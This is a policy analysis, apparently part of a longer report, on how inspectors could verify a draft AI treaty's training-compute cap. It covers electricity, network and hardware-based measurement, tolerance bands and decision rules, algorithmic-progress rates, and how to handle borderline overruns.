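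So far, the developer has supplied most of the evidence. A regulator can compare the developer's two estimates, but Erben and colleagues would treat a mismatch as evidence of non-compliance only if it was implausibly large, such as more than a factor of ten. A developer could therefore substantially underreport one estimate without the mismatch counting as evidence. If its hardware records show 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP and it falsely reports 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP by the other method, the estimates differ by a factor of slightly less than ten. Their geometric mean is about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold.

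Electricity use is one independent check on a compute count. The AI Act already requires providers to document the energy they use for training, and inspectors could install their own meters. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. At 40 percent utilization, the run would have taken about 68 days. If each chip and its supporting equipment draw about 1 kilowatt, the data center would have used about 27 gigawatt-hours.

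An inspector who saw only that figure could work backward to about 27 million chip-hours. In that time, the chips could perform 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP at their 16-bit peak speed. At 20 to 60 percent utilization, the estimate would fall to between 1.9 × 10^25 and 5.7 × 10^25. The inspector would also need to know the number format and whether the chips spent some of the time answering users' questions instead of training.

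Outsiders can establish an upper bound on training compute much more reliably than an exact total, because chips cannot exceed their peak speed. This is partly why Scher and colleagues would leave groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Using 8-bit numbers at 50 percent utilization, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24.

Network traffic can help show whether chips are training a model or running a finished one. Training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data, at least with the methods of 2025. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could therefore restrict some data centers to slow connections, so that they could serve users but not train large models. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from serving users, because chips spend much of their time generating answers in both.

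Cloud companies already collect data on their customers' chips, hours and network traffic for billing and maintenance. Erben and colleagues think regulators could use these records to check a developer's report, but the records usually give only an upper bound on training compute, because a customer may use the same chips for several purposes. A developer could also divide its work among several cloud companies, or own its data centers. About three-quarters of the world's data centers are outside Europe, so the EU would need help from other governments.

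Inspectors could also infer a finished model's training compute from its performance on tests. This requires no access to the data center, but the result is crude. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. A developer whose methods are a year ahead could therefore appear to have used three times as much compute as it did.

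Counters on the chips could, in principle, replace most of this guesswork. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors the data and instructions entering and leaving the chip. The second processor would sign its records with a secret key and erase the key if anyone tried to open the case. The processors could combine their records to certify that training a model took fewer than a stated number of operations, without revealing the exact total or the model's design. They could also certify that nobody had used a given set of chips to train a model above the limit.

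Such a system could be much more accurate than a power meter because it would not rely on a guess about utilization, but it does not exist yet. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, though they expect early ones to compromise on security. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip controls able to withstand a capable government would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress in the year after that estimate was published. Their draft therefore starts with inspectors who have continuous access to the chips. It also lets inspectors rerun a developer's declared work to check that the results match, and requires chips to stay off if nobody can verify their use.

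## How wide a compute tolerance should be and who answers for a borderline run

Suppose the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, is in force. A developer finishes a run, and inspectors estimate that it used 1.10 × 10^24 FLOP, 10 percent over the cap. Whether they should find a violation depends on how good the estimate is and which decision rule the parties have agreed on.

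The table applies the usual 5 percent level of risk. All compute figures are in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the cap is 1. In the first two rows, the standard uncertainty is a percentage of the cap. The last row assumes that 95 percent of estimates fall within a factor of two of the true total.

| Error in the estimate | Guarded acceptance: complies up to | Guarded rejection: violation above | Chance that a run measured at 1.10 exceeded the cap |
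|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.92 | 1.08 | 98% |
| 10 percent | 0.84 | 1.16 | 84% |
| Factor of two | 0.56 | 1.79 | 61% |

Under simple acceptance, the run is a violation in every row because 1.10 is more than 1. It also fails guarded acceptance in every row. Under guarded rejection, the inspectors can find a violation only if the standard uncertainty is 5 percent, the smallest of the three values.

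As with the pesticide rules, the treaty would also have to state whether the 10 percent is a share of the cap or of the reading. If it is a share of the reading, the line for a violation rises from 1.16 to 1.20.

The chances in the last column assume almost no prior knowledge. Suppose instead that honest developers aim for 0.95 of the cap and their true totals vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. If a run then reads 1.10 with a 10 percent uncertainty, there is only a 33 percent chance that it broke the cap. A rival government is unlikely to assume that the developer was honest, so fixed lines would be easier to agree on than case-by-case judgments of who can be trusted.

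Either guarded rule has a serious drawback if it is the only rule. Under guarded acceptance with a 10 percent uncertainty, a developer who wants a 95 percent chance of passing has to aim for 0.67 times the cap, and so gives up a third of the compute the treaty allows. Under guarded rejection with a factor-of-two error, a run has to reach 3.2 times the cap before inspectors have a 95 percent chance of catching it.

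### What a margin is worth in capability

Governments will want to know how much of a lead a margin could give a rival. They can estimate this by converting the margin into time. If developers' largest runs grow by a factor of g each year, a margin that multiplies the cap by m equals 12 × ln(m) / ln(g) months of growth.

Erben and colleagues reported in 2025 that training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, growth uses up a margin of 30 percent in about two months and a margin of a factor of two in about five and a half. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a newer figure of fivefold growth, the top of that range, as does the November 2026 update of *Trends in AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months.

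Under a binding cap, however, the largest runs would stop growing. A developer with extra compute would then have an advantage until its rivals found algorithms efficient enough to match it. The same formula gives how long that advantage would last if g is the yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency.

Estimates of that improvement vary widely. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a 2024 estimate based on 231 language models found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed falls several-fold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. The highest estimate, a 60-fold improvement per year, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Technical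 Governance Team at MIRI, the institute that published the draft treaty. It is based on the models that had reached each level of capability with the least compute so far, and it depends on subjective weights for the different levels.

The table shows what four margins are worth in months at these rates.

| Rate | 16 percent | 30 percent | 79 percent | Factor of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest runs grow 5-fold a year | 1.1 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 5.2 |
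| Compute needed halves every 8.4 months | 1.8 | 3.2 | 7.1 | 8.4 |
| Compute needed falls 10-fold a year | 0.8 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Compute needed falls 60-fold a year | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

Faster progress in algorithms shortens the lead that a margin gives a developer, because rivals catch up sooner. But the draft treaty also restricts research into better algorithms, and a compute tolerance becomes more valuable as those restrictions become more effective. If they held efficiency gains to only 20 percent a year, rivals would need about 17 months to match a developer who had used 30 percent more compute.

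*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. At fivefold annual growth, a factor of two equals about five months, or three-quarters of that lead, while 16 percent equals about five weeks. Neither government is likely to worry much about five weeks, but a five-month margin could look like a strategic concession.

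At first, a run slightly over 10^24 would not produce anything new, since the largest runs have probably already passed 10^26, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The danger would grow as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap partly as a buffer against such progress, which they put at threefold a year. At that rate, a 79 percent tolerance would use up more than six months of the buffer, and a 16 percent tolerance less than two. Inspectors who used the buffer to excuse measurement error would leave less of it for the algorithmic progress it was meant to cover.

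A single discovery could matter much more than any of these tolerances, because it could leave a cap too high however narrow the tolerance is. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

### What the draft treaty says about overruns

Most of the relevant provisions in the draft by Scher and colleagues are meant to prevent overruns. A state must submit an estimate for a run above 10^22 FLOP, and American and Chinese inspectors at the training site must then both approve the run in writing. Either can refuse or demand changes. During the run, the treaty's technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities.

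A state that discovers a run above the limits must report it and, if it is still going, halt it. The run can resume only with the technical body's approval. The draft does not explain how that approval fits with the ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP. A separate clause lets the technical body authorize larger runs for activities its director considers safe, such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations.

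The director can also change the cap immediately, for 30 days, if waiting would pose a security risk. After that, the change lapses unless the treaty's Executive Council approves it. The council's first members would be the United States and China, and each would have a veto.

None of the draft's first 14 articles sets a tolerance, a guard band or a level of confidence. One definition instead requires the parties to assume that any AI project that breaks the training limits without authorization aims to create superintelligence, meaning an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Read literally, this applies to an unauthorized run at 1.01 × 10^24 as much as to one at 10^27.

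That assumption could have grave consequences. The draft allows a state to take "protective actions" against projects aimed at superintelligence, including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on hardware. Such actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and except in emergencies the state must first try milder measures such as sanctions. But a state needs only "credible evidence" to act, and the council reviews the action afterward.

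The council can also determine that a state has broken the treaty, but its decisions require consensus, so the United States and China could each apparently block a finding against itself. Either could also block a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, on its own territory. In a dispute between the two, each government would have to apply its own decision rule to its own estimate, as the United States did with Soviet nuclear tests.

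Koopmanschap and Barten likewise leave open what should trigger a response to a violation and how states should resolve disputes.

### A possible rule for borderline runs

The table sets out one way to fill this gap. The parts credited to Scher and colleagues or to Erben and colleagues come from work on AI. The rest are inferences from other fields, and nobody has tried them on training runs. The numbers are based on an assumed standard uncertainty of 10 percent.

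| Question | Proposed answer | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| What does the tolerance cover? | Only error in measuring a run, up to 16 percent above the cap | Erben and colleagues suggest a margin of error without giving a size; the limit on its width is inferred from anti-doping and emissions rules |
| Is there a tolerance for bad forecasts? | No; developers must stop when their count reaches 8.4 × 10^23 | Prior estimates and approval are from Scher and colleagues; the stopping point is inferred from conformity assessment |
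| Who carries the doubt? | The developer when it seeks permission; the accuser when it alleges a violation | Inferred from the separation of permission and punishment in other fields |
| What must the state do? | Report the overrun and halt the run | Scher and colleagues; lighter treatment for prompt reporting is inferred from arms control |
| What if a state's runs are repeatedly near the cap? | The parties stop treating them as accidents | Inferred from the test-ban understanding and accounting rules |
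| What follows a doubtful result? | A pause and a second measurement, then an accusation if the result is clear | Halting and clarification are from Scher and colleagues; the order is inferred from laboratory standards and nuclear inspections |

### A tolerance for measurement error only

The main reason to limit the tolerance to measurement error is that developers would otherwise plan to use all of it. If the parties excused everything up to 1.5 × 10^24, that number would soon become the real cap, much as British drivers treat 35 mph as the limit in a 30 mph zone. States that want a higher cap can raise it openly. Finke expects an agreement to do this in steps as the parties meet agreed conditions. A wide tolerance would in effect raise the cap without anyone having to show that the larger runs were safe.

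The tolerance also should not cover disputes about the counting rule. Erben and colleagues point out that chip records may not distinguish training in one number format from other work done on the same chips in a simpler format. They recommend assuming the simplest format, which has the highest peak speed. This could double the count, so a developer who had used 6 × 10^23 FLOP might appear to have used 1.2 × 10^24. A 16 percent tolerance would not cover that difference, and one wide enough to cover it would be far too lenient for everyone else. The developer can avoid the problem by keeping training on separate chips.

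One objection is that this leaves no room for trivial breaches. Suppose a fault delays the stop command and perfect records show a total of 1.01 × 10^24. At fivefold annual growth, the excess equals about two days of growth, and treating it as a step toward superintelligence would be absurd. But a formal de minimis rule would encourage developers to aim for 1.01 × 10^24. The parties could instead treat such an excess as a breach that the state must report and correct, and reserve sanctions for larger or deliberate breaches.

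A more serious objection is that inspectors may not be able to measure compute to within 10 percent. Published data on 23 models suggest a standard uncertainty of about 30 percent for each of the usual methods. If that is right and the treaty kept the line at 1.16 times the cap, a run exactly at the cap would have a 31 percent chance of a false finding. Allowing for the larger error would move the line to about 1.64 times the cap.

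The parties could set the width of the tolerance by experiment before the cap took effect. American and Chinese inspectors, with full access to the records, could separately count the compute used in the same set of lawful training runs and compare their results, as anti-doping laboratories do. If the counts typically differed by much more than 10 percent, the parties would have to choose between a wider tolerance and more intrusive access, as negotiators did with nuclear tests.

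### Forecast errors and the power to stop

The test-ban understanding excused slight breaches because weapon designers could not predict a yield exactly or stop an explosion halfway. A developer can stop a training run before it reaches the cap, so it does not need the same allowance for a bad forecast.

Stopping early is also far better than trying to undo an overrun. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that it may be impossible to prove to other states that nobody has kept a copy of a finished model. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A model that took 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a few, so inspectors would also have to watch much smaller sites to be sure nobody was using it.

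With a 10 percent uncertainty, the developer should stop when its own running count reaches 8.4 × 10^23. That count includes any training after the main run, so if later training takes 20 percent of the total, as it did for DeepSeek-R1, the main run has to end at about 6.7 × 10^23.

Developers can fairly object that stopping early wastes money. They usually plan the last part of a run around a known end point, so a run they cut short may produce a worse model than a smaller run would have. But the developer chooses the plan and can leave room for an overrun. If it plans for 7.5 × 10^23 operations, the run can exceed the plan by 12 percent before it reaches the stopping point.

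Some training has no clear end. Erben and colleagues note that developers may move toward updating the same model continuously, so that compute builds up without separate runs. A forecast tolerance would make continuous training harder to police, because developers could claim a new allowance for each update. With a running count that carries over from one update to the next, the developer would still know when to stop. The draft treaty would need to state that successive updates count together.

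The case for leniency is strongest when the cap falls during a run. Suppose a developer has approval for 8 × 10^23 FLOP and has used 6 × 10^23 when the treaty's director cuts the cap to 5 × 10^23. The developer's forecast was right, but the run is now 20 percent over. Erben and colleagues advise regulators to avoid such surprises except in extraordinary circumstances, since training typically takes two to six months. If an emergency requires a lower cap, the developer should have to halt, but the compute it used before the change should not count as a violation. The parties to the Montreal Protocol took the same approach when they applied a stricter rounding rule only to future data.

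### Developer, state and verifier

When a developer asks for permission, uncertainty about the run's compute should count against it, because it designs the run and keeps the records. Guarded acceptance also gives the developer a reason to keep good records. With a factor-of-two error it has to stop at 5.6 × 10^23, but better records that reduce the error to 10 percent would let it continue to 8.4 × 10^23, a run 50 percent larger.

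Developers could object that the inspectors, who come from rival countries, may exaggerate the uncertainty. One of them might claim an error of 30 percent to lower the stopping point to about 6 × 10^23. Fixing the uncertainty in the treaty would prevent this, but only if the inspectors had to respect it. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, either inspector can refuse approval even if the plan is well below the cap. The parties could create a safe harbor that bars inspectors from refusing a plan because of its compute if the developer will stop at 8.4 × 10^23. Inspectors could still refuse it for other reasons, such as unapproved training methods.

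The state answers to the other parties for a company's overrun, because it has promised not to let anyone under its jurisdiction exceed the cap. This is reasonable, since only the state can compel a company to stop a run or admit inspectors. But a company can deceive its own government, so if the government reports the overrun promptly, halts the run and gives inspectors full access, the other parties could treat the breach as the company's and leave the penalty to domestic law.

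A government might abuse this lighter treatment by disguising its own project as a private firm's. The treatment should therefore exclude runs that the government funds or directs, and it should end if the government delays access or reports the run only after others have found it. Proving who directed a project may still be difficult.

A state should get the benefit of the doubt before it is accused of a violation. Finke expects damage to a state's reputation to be the main penalty for breaking such an agreement, unless the parties gain the means to shut down each other's chips. A false accusation would do much of that damage to a state that had complied.

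Verification is still weak, which is a problem for this rule. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the regimes it reviewed has an independent technical way to check reported training compute. If the inspectors' error is a factor of two, a run that actually reached 1.79 times the cap would escape a finding of violation half the time. Some people would conclude that the accused state should have to prove its innocence.

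A better answer is to let doubt justify a halt without treating it as proof of a breach. The draft by Scher and colleagues already requires chips to stay off when nobody can verify their use. An unnecessary halt delays the developer and costs it money, but it is much easier to reverse than sanctions or a military strike. The cost-ratio rule therefore supports halting a run on weaker evidence than an accusation would need.

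This would also deal with a state that refuses to hand over records. The state should not get a wider tolerance just because its refusal has made the measurement worse. The inspectors should use the same 16 percent margin, treat the refusal as a separate breach, and keep the chips off until they get the records.

### Runs that keep landing near the cap

Suppose a country completes 20 large runs a year, and each actually stops at 8.4 × 10^23. With a 10 percent measurement uncertainty, inspectors would by chance measure about one run a year above the cap, and four or more in only about one year in 60. The parties could therefore treat up to three such readings a year as ordinary error and a fourth as a reason to investigate. A country with fewer runs should have a smaller allowance.

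After the fourth reading, the other parties should stop presuming that these were accidents. They could require more inspectors or a lower stopping point for the state's next runs. The state should still keep the guard band, because a suspicious history does not make any single measurement more exact.

Several readings together can support a finding of violation even when no single reading does. Suppose inspectors measure five runs at 1.10 × 10^24 each, with independent errors of 10 percent. The uncertainty of the average is 10 percent divided by the square root of 5, or about 4.5 percent. This lowers the threshold for finding a violation from 1.16 × 10^24 for a single run to 1.07 × 10^24 for the average, and the measured average of 1.10 × 10^24 exceeds it.

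As with the estimates of Soviet tests, averaging does not remove an error that all the readings share. Inspectors would have to check for shared errors, such as a wrong utilization figure, before combining the results. Even then, the average could show that the country's runs as a group had exceeded the cap, but not which runs had done so. That may be enough to justify a complaint against the state, but not a penalty for a particular developer.

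The count should cover all of a country's developers and, as in Europe's subsidy rules, treat linked companies as one. An honest company may then face extra inspections because of its competitors' conduct. That burden is tolerable, but the parties should not fine a company for what its competitors did.

### Measuring again before an accusation

A reading between 1.00 and 1.16 × 10^24 should lead to a second measurement. If the first came from chip records, the second could come from electricity use or from rerunning part of the declared work. Suppose the first reading is 1.10 and the second, with an independent error of the same size, is 1.20. The average is 1.15, with an uncertainty of about 7 percent. This lowers the threshold for finding a violation from 1.16 to about 1.12, so the inspectors can find one. If the second reading is instead 1.02, the average is 1.06, which is too low to find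 a violation.

Even in that second case, the first reading is strong evidence that the developer ignored its approved stopping point, although it does not prove that the run broke the cap. A run that stopped at 8.4 × 10^23 would produce a first reading of 1.10 or more only about once in 240 times. The treaty could make ignoring the stopping point a lesser offense, which would let inspectors act without accusing anyone of seeking superintelligence.

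A second measurement is also useful when the first is far above the line, because a mistake about the number format could make a lawful run of 9 × 10^23 appear as 1.8 × 10^24. Inspectors should rule out such mistakes before they rely on the guard band, which covers only ordinary error.

A second measurement could give a cheater time to finish, because the draft's timetable for disputes gives the accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. Scher and colleagues set the five-day deadline at half the ten days in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and they accept that it may need to be shorter still. At half their rated speed, 10,000 H100 chips would add about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 36 hours and 2.1 × 10^24 in five days. A borderline run could therefore triple in size before the state had to explain it.

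The run should stop as soon as a doubtful reading appears, and the measurement should follow. Inspectors at declared sites could do this without a challenge inspection, so neither government could veto it. A developer cleared by the result would have lost several days of work on chips that could have run other approved tasks in the meantime.

This leniency need not extend to secret projects. States must report every run above 10^22 FLOP, and an undeclared run measured at 1.10 × 10^24 FLOP is 110 times that limit. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, the run would still be 11 times the reporting limit, so inspectors could establish the failure to report without deciding whether the run also crossed the cap.
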